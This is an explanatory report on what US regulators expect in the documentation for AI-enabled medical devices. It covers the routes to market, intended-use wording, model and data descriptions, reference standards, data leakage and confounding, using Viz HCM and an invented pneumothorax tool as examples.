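# Documentation requirements for AI-enabled medical devices

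## What an AI-enabled medical device is and who reads its documentation

A medical device is a product whose maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Unlike a drug, it does not work mainly through chemical action in the body. Under US law, software can be a device on its own. An AI-enabled device has at least one software function that uses an AI model to achieve its medical purpose. Before a company may sell one in the United States, it must usually send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a file that explains what the device is for, what data the company used to build and test it, how well it works and what can go wrong. Regulators elsewhere ask for similar information under other names.

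The FDA keeps a public list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorized. In January 2025, the agency put the total at more than 1,000. *CDRH New* (2026), the news log of the FDA's device center, shows that the list was most recently updated on September 4, 2026.

Viz HCM, made by Viz.ai, is a fairly typical entry. It analyzes a 12-lead electrocardiogram (ECG), a standard recording of the heart's electrical activity, for signs of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle that is uncommon and hard to diagnose. When it finds them, a clinician gets a notification in a mobile app, reviews the patient's records and decides whether to order imaging. The software does not make the diagnosis, and clinicians must not treat the absence of a notification as proof that the heart is healthy.

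The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Viz HCM*, which summarizes its decision to allow the product onto the market, reports that Viz HCM flagged 199 of 291 patients who had the disease (68.4%) and correctly passed over 2,880 of 2,905 who did not (99.1%). Because the disease is rare, most flags would still be wrong. If 2 people in 1,000 have it, the rate used in the summary, screening 100,000 people would produce about 137 correct flags, 63 missed cases and roughly 860 false alarms, so only 13.7% of flags would be right. The FDA accepted this because follow-up testing carries little risk and the disease is otherwise easy to miss. But a doctor who doesn't know that most flags are wrong is likely to misread them, which is a strong reason to require documentation.

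This report distinguishes between a model and a device. FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) defines a model as a "mathematical construct that generates an inference or prediction based on new input data". The device is the whole product, including the model. In Viz HCM, the model turns an ECG tracing into a result, while the device also includes the app, the notifications, the checks on the incoming signal and the instructions. A device can therefore be poor even if its model is accurate, for instance if it accepts tracings from ECG machines on which nobody tested it. The manufacturer is the company that makes the device and is responsible for it. FDA documents often call the manufacturer the sponsor or the applicant while a submission is under review.

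### Three routes to market

A new device starts in the strictest class. Any device that was not on sale before May 28, 1976 falls automatically into class III, whatever its actual risk, and needs full approval unless the FDA decides otherwise. The agency explains the mechanism in the Federal Register's *Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging Software* (2026), an order about a program from Caption Health that estimates how much of its blood the heart pumps out with each beat. (The Federal Register is the US government's daily journal of rules and notices.)

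A manufacturer whose device stays in class III files for premarket approval (PMA), the route for high-risk devices. It has to use evidence about its own product to show a reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. It cannot rely on similarity to a marketed product to make up for missing data.

The De Novo route is for a new kind of device whose risk is low or moderate. The manufacturer argues that no comparable device exists and that general controls, alone or with special controls, can keep this one acceptably safe and effective. General controls are the rules that apply to all devices, and special controls are binding requirements for one type of device. If the FDA agrees, it moves the device into class I or II and creates a new device type. Caption Health's software came to market this way, as did Viz HCM in 2023.

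The first device of a type makes the third route, the 510(k) submission, available to other manufacturers. In a 510(k), named after a section of the statute, the manufacturer compares its device with a predicate, a device already legally on the market, and has to show "substantial equivalence". Broadly, the two must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. The FDA states in the 2025 draft that it can find an AI-enabled device equivalent to one without AI if the device meets those conditions. The strength of a 510(k) file therefore depends a good deal on the manufacturer's choice of predicate.

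The FDA describes the 510(k) as the less burdensome process, but that refers more to evidence than to speed. The law gives the agency 120 days to decide a De Novo request, yet Caption Health waited 149 calendar days and Viz.ai waited 205. Tempus AI, which filed a 510(k) for software that flags possible pulmonary hypertension, waited 270 days, according to the dates in FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database. Calendar days include any time a company spends answering the agency's questions, and three cases are too few to establish a typical wait. Still, a company planning a launch can't assume that a 510(k) will be faster.

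The special controls written for a device in a De Novo decision also apply to later devices of the same type, including those made by other companies. Innolitics, a medical software consultancy, counted two De Novo decisions for AI devices in the second quarter of 2026, one for software that helps classify Parkinsonian syndromes from brain scans and one for an aid to assessing burn wounds.

In a December 2025 notice, the FDA (2025) asked for comments on exempting several kinds of radiology software from the 510(k) requirement, including programs that triage scans or help detect disease on them. A further notice on exemption for such devices followed in September 2026, and manufacturers in that field should read it before preparing any documents. Exempt devices do not need a 510(k) submission, but they must still meet the special controls.

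### Three readers

FDA reviewers see the most documentation. As the agency's 2025 draft guidance describes it, a complete marketing submission generally includes a description of the device, its user interface and labeling, a risk assessment, an account of the data, the model and how the manufacturer developed it, validation results, plans for monitoring performance, cybersecurity documents and a public summary. Reviewers may ask for more, and companies can talk to the agency before they file.

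Users get the labeling, which is all the written or displayed material that comes with the device. For Viz HCM, this includes a description of the patients and ECG hardware it supports, a summary of the tests and their results, and a warning not to rule out follow-up just because no flag appeared.

The public gets the submission summary, which the FDA posts after authorization. The twelve-page summary for Viz HCM gives a good deal of information about the test patients but almost none about the model. In it, the FDA notes that Viz.ai supplied a detailed description of the machine learning model but does not include that description, so a reader cannot learn what kind of model it is or how strong a signal has to be before the software raises a flag. The FDA does not publish trade secrets or confidential commercial information, and manufacturers tend to count a model's design as both.

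Publishing even a partial summary lets outsiders check the regulator's reasoning. In its summary for Viz HCM, the FDA names missed disease as the primary risk and then judges the specificity "sufficiently high to address the risk of false negatives". But specificity measures how often a device correctly gives a negative result for people without the disease. Missed cases depend on sensitivity, and the device missed 92 of 291 cases. This may be only a drafting slip, but it appears in the paragraph that weighs benefit against risk.

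### What binds and what is advice

FDA documents vary in how compulsory they are, and much confusion about AI device files comes from treating them all alike. They rank roughly as follows.

| Source | Example | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | Binds manufacturers and the FDA; only Congress can change it |
| Regulation | Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, such as part 820 on quality systems | Binds every manufacturer within its scope |
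| Special controls | Section 870.2380 of the same title, for devices like Viz HCM | Bind every device of one type |
| Final guidance | *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* | Recommends; another approach will do if it satisfies the law |
| Draft guidance | The January 2025 draft on AI-enabled devices | Proposes; not yet in force even as a recommendation |

Special controls rank below general regulations here only because they are narrower. They are still regulation, and a device that fails to meet them falls outside its class II type and returns to class III. In guidance documents, by contrast, the FDA uses "should" for something it suggests or recommends but does not require, so a manufacturer reading quickly can check the verb to tell a recommendation from a requirement.

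Special controls are mandatory requirements that the FDA writes into regulations through classification orders, and it has published many such orders for AI software in 2026. The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026) reported two that appeared on November 30. One covers software that analyzes video from a camera the patient has swallowed and points the clinician to images of suspected lesions. FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for NaviCam ProScan* describes the first such device. The special controls for that type address algorithm failure, false positives and electromagnetic compatibility, among other risks. The other order covers software that predicts, from medical images and clinical data, how far the treated zone will extend after a procedure to destroy tissue, and it stems from FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for BioTraceIO Lite*. Both classifications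 date from December 2023, so the agency took almost three years to add them to the Code of Federal Regulations. That lag is normal, and the one for Caption Health's classification was more than three years.

The Caption Health order, which the Federal Register published on June 17, 2026, is worth reading in full because it shows how the FDA bases requirements on risks. The agency first identifies the type of device. It then lists the risks to health and the measures that address each one, such as testing and certain labeling for inaccurate output. Finally, it lists the numbered requirements.

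- The manufacturer must describe the algorithms in detail, with their inputs, outputs and limitations.
- It must describe the training data, including how people annotated the images and which important groups of patients the data contain.
- It must test performance with objective measures, on enough cases from important groups to give an estimate and a confidence interval for each.
- It must document and assess the changes it plans to make later under a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), a way of getting future changes authorized in advance.
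- It must put a specified set of facts in the labeling, including the situations in which the device may fail.

One sentence reads: "The test dataset must be independent from data used in training/development". The same words stand in the special controls for Viz HCM's type, so the FDA evidently works from a common stock of clauses. It also adjusts them. The Viz HCM controls call for an assessment of whether users will misinterpret the output, and for test data from at least three geographically diverse sites, separate from the sites that supplied training data. The Caption Health order has neither demand. A manufacturer has to read the order for its own device type and cannot rely on a neighbor's. (The Viz HCM controls applied from August 3, 2023, although the order that codified them took effect only on September 11, 2026, as Blankenship (2026), in *FDA Sets New Rules for AI Software That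 Flags Possible Heart Conditions*, reported.)

Binding requirements can still leave room for interpretation. Viz.ai trained its model on patients from the United States, Israel, Germany and Brazil, but tested the device on patients from three Massachusetts hospitals, two in the Boston area and one in nearby Salem. The FDA accepted this evidence in the same decision that established the three-site rule. Sites evidently do not have to be far apart to be "geographically diverse", and a later applicant can cite this decision.

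### From the 2019 proposal to a draft that is still a draft

When Viz HCM reached the market, the FDA had no guidance on what the whole file for an AI device should contain. Reviewers in 2023 checked its software documents against general software guidance from 2005 and its security documents against guidance from 2014. The agency had been working toward more specific guidance for years. In 2019 it proposed a framework for AI software that changes after release, which later led to PCCPs. In 2021 it issued guiding principles for good machine learning practice with the Canadian and British regulators, and in 2024 the three regulators added principles on transparency. Both sets of principles are short and do not specify what a company should put in a submission.

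The FDA's draft guidance of January 7, 2025 describes the recommended documentation at length, from the device description to a sample model card (a short structured summary of a model's purpose, data, performance and limits). In the accompanying notice, the FDA asked the public whether the recommended documents were adequate for newer technology such as generative AI. Comments on the draft closed on April 7, 2025, and the FDA returned to the subject in a separate discussion paper in August 2026.

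For fiscal year 2026, the FDA put the final version of the guidance on its B-list, which holds guidance it means to publish as resources permit. Its website still labeled the document a draft in July 2026. The fiscal year 2027 list, released on October 1, 2026, made finalizing the guidance one of the agency's top priorities for the next twelve months, as Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. The device center's news log showed no final version up to November 25, 2026.

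The device center intends to publish the documents on its A-list but does not always publish them. Of the 15 documents on its lists for fiscal year 2025, it published 11 and abandoned four, all from the A-list, according to FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)*. The center has also committed, as resources permit, to act on 80% of drafts within three years after comments close, which for this draft means by April 2028. It acted in time on 14 of the 15 drafts it issued in fiscal year 2022, though acting can mean withdrawing a draft or reopening it for comment. A final text by September 2027 seems likely, and it may well differ from the draft.

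Anyone who files before then must satisfy the statute, the regulations and any special controls for the device type, and should follow the final software guidance unless there is a good reason not to. The draft is not binding, but the FDA based it on its experience reviewing AI-enabled devices, so it is probably the best available guide to the questions a reviewer will ask. A company that leaves out something the draft recommends would be wise to have an explanation ready.

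## Writing the intended use and describing the device and its model

A company has to decide what it will claim the software is for before it drafts any other part of the file. The intended use is the general purpose of the device, such as helping a radiologist find urgent cases. The indications for use name the condition, the patients and the setting. Most of the submission supports these statements. In a 510(k), they also limit the choice of predicate, and a company that claims too much may have to prepare a De Novo request instead.

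FDA regulations let the agency look beyond the company's own statement and infer the intended use from a product's labeling, advertising, design and the way people sell it. In a warning letter to WHOOP, which makes a wearable that estimates blood pressure, the agency held that such an estimate is "inherently associated" with diagnosing abnormal blood pressure, so a wellness claim could not keep the product from being a device. The agency reversed itself in January 2026, as Gonzalez and Newberger explain in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026). A company may now offer a noninvasive estimate of blood pressure as a wellness feature if it intends the number solely for wellness, validates any values that resemble clinical ones and does not prompt specific clinical action, among other conditions. The same sensor is a medical device if the company advertises it as a way to detect hypertension.

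### When decision-support software is not a device

Congress narrowed the definition of a device in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. The act excludes some clinical decision support, meaning software that helps clinicians make decisions about patients. To qualify, a software function must meet all four of these conditions:

- It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from a system such as an ECG machine.
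- It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as practice guidelines.
- It supports health care professionals, or gives them recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, without relying primarily on the software.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a final guidance revised on January 6 and reissued on January 29, explains how the agency interprets these conditions. The condition about images and signals rules out many AI products. Software that reads X-rays, ECG waveforms, genetic sequences or continuous glucose readings remains a device even if its claims are modest, so Viz HCM could not have qualified. Software that advises patients or caregivers does not qualify either. Software that works only from ordinary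 medical information, such as a single blood pressure reading or laboratory result, may qualify.

The 2026 revision matters most for software that gives one answer. In the 2022 version, the FDA treated a single specific recommendation, or a risk score for a particular disease, as the output of a device. Critics thought this went beyond the statute. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, and Senator Bill Cassidy challenged the FDA's reading in an April 2024 letter, according to Reason Foundation's *Comments to the Department of Health and Human Services*. The FDA still holds that a specific output or directive fails the condition about recommendations. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies, the FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device requirements. Gonzalez and Newberger find it unclear why the FDA did not change its interpretation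 instead. Under this approach, the software is still legally a device, and the FDA can later decide to enforce the requirements.

The agency illustrates the policy with pairs of examples in which changing one phrase changes the result. The policy allows a program to predict a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test, but the FDA keeps the program under oversight if it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours. A program may also turn a radiologist's findings into a draft report with a suggested diagnosis, but not if it analyzes the image to produce those findings. The policy allows estimates of the risk of death within 90 days of a lung transplant, but the FDA sets no cutoff between 24 hours and 90 days. It also gives no general test for when only one option is clinically appropriate. A company whose product falls between the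 examples would benefit from asking the agency for feedback before filing, through its Q-Submission program.

Software that falls outside device law still needs documentation. The FDA advises developers to describe the intended users and patients, the required inputs, the general method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies, so that clinicians can check a recommendation for themselves. The software should also tell the clinician when a patient's data are missing or corrupted. Much of this would also appear in a device file, but for non-device software no FDA reviewer checks it before doctors start using the product, which is why the change worries some people. Goodman and Morgan (2026), in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, called for research to keep pace with deployment. Gonzalez and Newberger thought the FDA had often been too cautious about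 low-risk software, but they also warned that poorly validated risk scores could endanger patients.

### Models that hospitals build for themselves

None of the four conditions depends on who built the software, so a hospital that trains a model on its own scans and uses it only on its own patients faces the same question as a company, although it sells nothing. Penn LDI's *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety* reports that many academic centers are building their own AI systems. The Reason Foundation argues that hospitals may hold back from using decision-support tools widely because they cannot tell who must validate and maintain them or report harm.

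Gottlieb, now at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), has proposed in *JAMA Health Forum* that Congress write separate rules for models that academic medical centers develop and use, rather than regulate them as commercial devices or leave them unregulated. Three experts backed the plan in interviews for *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, an article from RAPS, the professional society for regulatory affairs. AEI's earlier *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine* complained that device rules had led many makers of electronic medical records to leave analytical tools out of their software to avoid FDA review.

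Some pathologists want locally built AI to be treated like the tests that laboratories have long developed and validated themselves, with a pathologist responsible for the results. *The case for homebrew AI in diagnostic pathology* (2025) argues for this approach because many useful tools, such as those for rare cancers, will never attract a commercial maker. *Advancing homebrew AI in diagnostic practice* emphasizes that a laboratory can also tune a model to its own stains, scanners and patients. These pathologists feared that a new FDA rule on laboratory-developed tests would end local development, but a federal court struck the rule down in March 2025. Jackson, Sendak and colleagues (2024), in *Regulation of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, went further and proposed adapting the federal law on laboratory quality to clinical AI in general.

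European law already lets hospitals build and use their own devices without the usual conformity assessment if they meet safety and quality standards, do not make the devices on an industrial scale, and cannot meet their patients' needs with an equivalent product on the market. A pending reform would let them transfer such devices to other hospitals in some circumstances, according to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*.

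The argument for applying ordinary device rules to hospital-built models is that a missed cancer does the patient the same harm whether a company or a hospital trained the model. When a hospital builds, tests and uses its own model, nobody outside the hospital has to examine the evidence. Stanford Law School's *JAMA Report Co-Authored by Stanford Professor Michelle Mello Calls for Stronger Oversight* (2025) lists expanded FDA oversight among the main recommendations of an October 2025 report on health care AI more broadly.

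Local testing is an advantage for hospitals because it measures performance on the patients the model will serve, but it is much weaker evidence about patients elsewhere. Separate rules for hospital-built models therefore look easier to defend when a model stays where it was built than when other hospitals adopt it. Data on how often hospital-built and commercial models fail would help settle whether separate rules are justified, but the argument has mostly been about cost, access and principle. Meanwhile, a hospital has good reason to write down the intended use and describe its model as a manufacturer would, because it will need both if it ever licenses the software to a company.

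### From a vague claim to a precise one

Suppose a company has built software that looks for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung caused by air leaking into the space around it. (The product is invented.) Its first attempt at an intended use reads: "The software uses AI to assist doctors with chest X-rays." A reviewer cannot tell from this whether the software finds disease, sorts the radiologist's queue or drafts reports. These are different products, with different predicates and tests. A better version would be:

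> The software is used in US hospital emergency departments. It analyzes frontal chest X-rays of patients aged 22 or older, taken on the fixed digital X-ray systems listed in the labeling. It flags images with signs of pneumothorax so that a radiologist can read them sooner. The radiologist reads every image and does not treat the absence of a flag as evidence that the lung is normal.

Each added phrase gives the company something to prove.

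| Phrase | Evidence the company will need |
|---|---|
| Frontal chest X-rays | Test results for that view, and a check that rejects other views |
| Patients aged 22 or older | The ages of the test patients, with results by age group |
| Systems listed in the labeling | Results for each listed system, or a reason why one can stand in for another |
| US hospital emergency departments | Test images from several such departments, and a justification for any foreign data |
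| Signs of pneumothorax | An expert reading or other reliable truth for every test image, and enough small as well as large collapses |
| So that a radiologist can read them sooner | The time from image to flag, and evidence that flagged images move up the queue |
| Does not treat the absence of a flag as evidence | A warning in the labeling, and evidence that radiologists understand it |

In its 2025 draft, the FDA recommends roughly what the Viz HCM controls require for test sites, except that it suggests three sites in the United States.

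Narrower wording saves work but also loses the company customers. By specifying fixed X-ray systems, this company avoids testing portable ones. But emergency departments often use portable machines for patients who are too sick to move, and some of those patients most need a quick reading. A hospital might reasonably decide that the device is of little use to it. The company should decide whether to include portable machines before it collects test data, because it cannot add them to the claim later without new evidence.

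### The device description

In the draft, the FDA separates the description of the whole device from that of the model. The device description shows a reviewer how the product fits into care. It begins with a plain statement that the device uses AI and an explanation of how the AI serves the intended use.

For inputs, the company states what data the device receives, whether a person enters the data or it arrives automatically, and which equipment and imaging protocols are compatible. For outputs, it describes what the user receives. The pneumothorax software receives X-rays automatically from the hospital's image archive and places a flag in the radiologist's queue. Its model produces a score between 0 and 1 that the radiologist never sees. The company has to describe both the score and the flag, and explain how the software converts the score into a flag.

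The FDA defines users broadly to include the radiologist who interprets the flag, the technician who installs the software, and the administrators who decide how to deploy it. The company describes users' qualifications and the training it expects them to have or will provide. It also describes the setting, such as a clinic, a hospital ward or a patient's home.

The documentation next describes the workflow: what leads someone to use the device, what they do with its output, and how much of the task it automates compared with current care. Here, the radiologist still reads every image, and the software changes only the order. If it removed apparently normal images from the queue, the same model would be far riskier because nobody would be likely to catch its misses. The company would then need a different intended use and much stronger evidence.

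The company should also describe installation, maintenance, any calibration that users must perform, and how they can tell when it is due. If the product consists of several connected applications, such as one for patients and another for clinicians, the description should cover all of them. The FDA welcomes diagrams and video, which may explain a workflow better than text.

Settings that users can change need particular care, because performance at one setting is poor evidence of performance at another. Users may be able to change alert thresholds, inputs, image overlays and sometimes parameters of the model itself. The company should explain who may change each setting, what qualifications that person needs, and whether a change affects one patient, one site or a whole hospital network. If the device has several preset thresholds, the company should give the range of performance for each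 and explain how it chose them. Users also need to know which setting is active. If an administrator raises the alert threshold without telling the radiologists, they may see few flags and assume that little is wrong.

### The model description

The model description belongs with the software documentation and covers every model in the device. The company describes each model's inputs and outputs, its architecture (the type and arrangement of its computing parts) and its parameters (the numbers it learns in training). If several models work together, a diagram of how their outputs combine is particularly useful.

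Features are the input properties a model uses to make its prediction. In a model that uses patient records, they might be age, temperature and laboratory results, and the company should explain how it selected them. Listing the features can expose a serious flaw. UC San Diego's *Response to the White House Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* describes a sepsis model, used at several health systems, that relied on whether intravenous antibiotics had been prescribed. A doctor who had prescribed them already suspected an infection, so the warning was of little use. A reviewer who saw antibiotics in the feature list could have asked about this immediately. A neural network that learns directly from pixels has no such list, so it is harder to tell what it relies on.

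The loss function is the formula that measures the model's errors during training, and training adjusts the parameters to make the loss small. For the pneumothorax model, the company might use this one for each image:

loss = −[w · y · log(q) + (1 − y) · log(1 − q)]

Here y is 1 if the patient has a pneumothorax and 0 otherwise, q is the model's score, and w is a weight that increases the penalty for missed cases. An ideally trained model's score equals the true probability, p, when w is 1, and wp / (wp + 1 − p) otherwise. If w is 10 and an image has a 10% chance of showing a pneumothorax, the score will be about 0.53, and anyone who took that as a probability would overestimate the risk fivefold.

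This is why the FDA also wants to know how the company chose its threshold and whether it calibrated the output. The threshold is the score at which the device acts. With the weight of 10, a threshold of 0.5 would flag every image with at least a 9% chance of pneumothorax, which may be sensible, but a reader could take 0.5 to mean a 50% chance. Calibrating the output means adjusting the scores to match observed frequencies, so that about 20% of images that score 0.2 show the condition. (This is separate from the calibration that users perform on equipment.) A reviewer needs to know the loss function, the threshold and the calibration method to understand what a flag means.

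The company then explains whether people labeled the training examples, which method adjusted the model's parameters, and how it limited memorization of individual cases. It lists the hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the size of each adjustment. It should also plot the loss on each subset of the development data. If the loss keeps falling on the training images but rises on the images set aside for tuning, the model is probably memorizing. The company also describes processing before and after the model runs, artificial or altered training images, and checks on the quality of incoming data.

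Many companies adapt a pre-trained model, meaning one already trained on other data. The FDA recommends naming the dataset used for that training and explaining how the company obtained the model. Naming the dataset may be difficult when the original developer has not disclosed it, as with many open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

The draft also sets an overall standard that the description should allow "a competent AI practitioner to produce an equivalent model". Patent law similarly requires an inventor to describe an invention well enough for a skilled person to make it, although patents are public and device files are largely confidential. The FDA does not define "equivalent". A sensible reading is that someone who followed the description with comparable data should get a model that works in the same way and performs about as well. The term is unlikely to mean an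 identical copy, since training usually involves some randomness and the practitioner would need the same data. A description such as "We trained a deep neural network on a large set of X-rays" would clearly not meet the standard. A company can test its description by giving it to an engineer from another project and asking what is missing.

### Mistakes that are easy to make

A company's website can contradict its carefully written indications. If the site advertises the pneumothorax software as a tool that "detects lung disease", the company has claimed a purpose that it never tested and the FDA never authorized. The risk is greatest for companies trying to keep their products outside FDA oversight. JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* (2026) warns that references to disease, or claims that suggest clinical decision-making, can bring even lower-risk software under that oversight. Putting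 "decision support" on the packaging does not prevent this, because such terms do not determine regulatory status by themselves, as *High Time for Pathology AI* points out. Regulatory staff should therefore check sales material against the indications before the company publishes it.

A company may also describe its main model in detail but omit third-party components, such as a purchased program that rejects blurred images, although the draft expressly covers third-party quality checks. Patients whose images are rejected get no result. If the program rejects images of patients with obesity more often than others, the device may look accurate only because difficult cases were excluded. The purchase contract should give the company the right to the supplier's technical information, since the company will have less leverage once its product depends on the component.

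The word "validation" can also cause confusion. Machine learning engineers often call the data they use for tuning a "validation set", but in device law validation means objective evidence that the finished device meets the needs of its intended use. The FDA asks companies not to use the word for training or tuning, because a reviewer could mistake development results for the final test. Confusion also arises when engineers keep improving the model after the test and describe the newer version in the file. The company should identify the version it tested, list every difference from the version it will release, and assess whether any of them could affect safety or effectiveness.

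## Documenting the training and test data

Much of what an AI-enabled device does comes from patterns learned from training data and never written down, so an engineer can't fully explain how it works by describing its parts, as they could with an infusion pump. The FDA therefore treats the data as part of how the device works, and its 2025 draft borrows a term from drug review: "the model is part of the mechanism of action". Test data matter because a good result is weak evidence of how well the device works if the test patients were easier to diagnose than patients in practice or too much like the training patients.

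Under the draft, a company should provide largely the same information about its development data and its test data. It should describe the development data in the software description and the test data with the performance testing, and it should point out and justify any differences between the two sets. *FDA Would Like to Join You in the Sandbox* (Lenz and Baumhardt, 2025) notes that the FDA's final guidance on PCCPs also recommends practices for managing data.

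### Where the data came from

The FDA wants the company to name each clinical site, give it a unique identifier and use that identifier throughout the submission. The company should also state when it collected the data, how many cases it has, which patients it included or excluded, how it guarded against human error and what the dataset lacks. If it used an existing database, it should explain why data collected for another purpose are suitable for this one. If the data come from routine care, it should assess their relevance and reliability. Billing codes, for example, may show which patients a hospital treated for pneumothorax, but not which X-rays show one.

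The company may remove incorrect, duplicate or incomplete records from the development data if it describes what it did. It should process test data only in ways that match what the device will encounter in use. If engineers delete blurred X-rays from the test set, the released software must also reject blurred X-rays, because otherwise the test would be easier than actual use.

Synthetic data are artificial records that imitate real ones, such as those made by computer simulation. The draft allows them if the company fully explains how it generated them and why they are fit for the purpose. It does not bar them from the test set, but a company that relied on generated images for its main result would find that hard to justify, because the test would partly measure the generator's quality.

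The company also describes how it stores both sets, keeps them secure and tracks their versions. Version control sounds clerical. Without it, though, nobody can show which images trained the model under test, or whether an image moved from one set to the other. For the invented pneumothorax software, a summary might look like this (the numbers are invented too):

| Item | Development data | Test data |
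|---|---|---|
| Sites | Six named hospitals, D1 to D6 | Four named US hospitals, T1 to T4 |
| Dates | 2019 to 2023 | January to June 2025 |
| Size | 80,000 X-rays from 52,000 patients | 2,400 X-rays, one per patient |
| Cleaning | Duplicates and images without a recorded age removed | No removals beyond what the released software would reject |
| Labels | One radiologist per image, and a second for a sample | Three radiologists working separately, with CT scans |
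| Storage | Version 4.2, open to the engineers | Version 1.0, locked; a separate team controls access |

### How the company decides who has the disease

Every accuracy figure comes from comparing the device's output with a reference standard, the best available truth about each patient. The FDA asks how the company established the reference standard, how uncertain it is, and how the company handled cases where it was unclear or missing. If clinicians supplied the standard, the company gives their number and qualifications, the protocol they followed, the information they saw, and how it combined their opinions. It also reports how much they disagreed and whether that is normal for the task.

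*Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* (Basar, Seker and colleagues, 2026) illustrates most of these steps. The researchers tested the product on 940 patients from four hospitals in Turkey and Bulgaria. They used CT scans to confirm each abnormality, because CT shows things that an X-ray can miss. For conditions that change quickly, such as pneumothorax, the CT had to fall within two days of the X-ray. At each hospital, a thoracic radiologist with at least five years' experience and at least one trainee read both images without seeing the AI's output. If they were still unsure, they consulted a second thoracic radiologist. The readers settled every label by consensus instead of reading separately first, so the researchers could not calculate how often the readers would have disagreed. A manufacturer that wants to report disagreement between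 readers has to plan for separate readings from the start.

The readers also decided whether each abnormality on the CT was reasonably visible on the X-ray, and only visible ones counted as disease. That suits a product that reads X-rays, but it means the software was not penalized for missing a pneumothorax that the readers thought invisible, and correctly marking one counted as a false alarm. A company that follows this method should say so next to its results, because its sensitivity figure covers only pneumothorax that a radiologist can see on the X-ray.

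Small errors in the reference standard can badly distort a device's measured performance when the disease is uncommon. Suppose 50 of 1,000 X-rays show a pneumothorax, and the readers find all 50 but also mislabel 10 normal images as positive. A perfect device would flag only the 50 true cases, so it would appear to miss 10 of 60, and its measured sensitivity would be 83%.

The draft has a separate list for annotation, the labels and markings that people add to the data. The company describes the annotators' expertise and instructions, how it checked their consistency, how it settled disagreements and how it will correct wrong labels. The FDA recommends that annotators work without knowing one another's decisions.

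### Keeping the test data apart

Development data include the images used to train the model, the data used to tune it, and the data used to check the tuned model. The file should list which data were used for each step. None of these steps counts as the final test. The FDA asks what controls kept the test data away from the people who built the model, because engineers who have seen test results can adjust the model to suit them, even without meaning to.

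Leakage occurs, often by accident, when information about the test data reaches the model or its developers. Suppose each patient has three X-rays, and an engineer randomly assigns 80% of the images to training and 20% to testing. For any test image, the chance that at least one of the patient's other two images went into training is about 1 − 0.2², or 96%. The model can then score well partly by recognizing ribs and pacemakers it has seen before. Developers usually avoid this by putting all of a patient's data in the same set. *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence* describes this practice for ECG models. A pre-trained model can cause a less obvious leak if its original developer trained it on public images that the device company later used for testing.

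Keeping training and test patients separate is the minimum. The ECG review *Translational maturity of artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography varies across cardiovascular diseases* ranks tests from least to most demanding: other patients from the same source, patients from a later period, an independent institution, several institutions, and several countries. It also distinguishes external testing from prospective testing, in which researchers fix the plan before they collect the cases. If a company recruits new patients at the hospital that supplied its training data, its test is prospective but not external. The FDA draft says that test data should generally come from sites that did not help develop the device, and that the company should justify its choice.

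### When a model learns the machine instead of the disease

Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine and everyone else on a fixed one. Most patients with pneumothorax are X-rayed on the portable machine, whose images look slightly different. A model can then lower its training loss by learning to recognize the portable machine, without learning much about lungs. This is called confounding, and it happens when a feature unrelated to the disease is correlated with it in the data. The FDA's examples are a dataset in which one instrument imaged all the diseased patients and another in which photographs of melanoma include a ruler.

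*Stable but Wrong* (2026) reports an experiment on real chest X-rays, selected so that each diagnosis always went with one way of acquiring the image. The model reached 97.9% accuracy on test data with the same link, but about 40% on test data that broke it. The drop should be smaller with ordinary datasets, because the researchers deliberately made the link perfect, but neither the training curve nor the first test revealed the problem. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* describes the same pattern in another imaging technique, where a model trained on data without such a link performed consistently on every test set.

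Testing on new patients does not catch this if their data contain the same link. *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, a study protocol on prostate biopsies, warns of this problem with slide scanners. The FDA therefore asks for evidence that the data represent the intended patients and conditions of use. The company describes disease severity and subtypes, other illnesses, age, sex, race, ethnicity, equipment, imaging protocols and clinical settings, and reports results by group. If some of this information is missing, the company explains why and justifies using the data.

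Separate totals for machines and diagnoses can hide a link between the two. If half the images come from each of two machines and half the patients are ill, both totals look balanced even when every ill patient was scanned on the same machine. The file should include a table that counts ill and healthy patients for each machine and each site.

AI software may perform worse on equipment that differs from the equipment used in training. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a commercial iCAD product on 22,673 mammograms from six Swiss screening sites, which used three models of machine. At a single threshold, the software caught 83.8% of cancers overall, which hid a gap between 90.5% on the Siemens and GE machines and 65.7% on the Philips machine. An iCAD executive told the researchers that the training images came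 mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, but no detailed account of the training data was public.

A lower threshold for the Philips machine raised its figure to 77.1%. That is probably slightly too high, because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same mammograms they used to measure the results. The Philips group had only 35 cancers, and each site used one machine at a time, so the study can't fully separate the machine's effect from the site's. The study also simulated the software working alone, although iCAD intends it to assist radiologists. Even so, a purchaser with a Philips machine would want to know all this before using the software.

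### New hospitals and foreign patients

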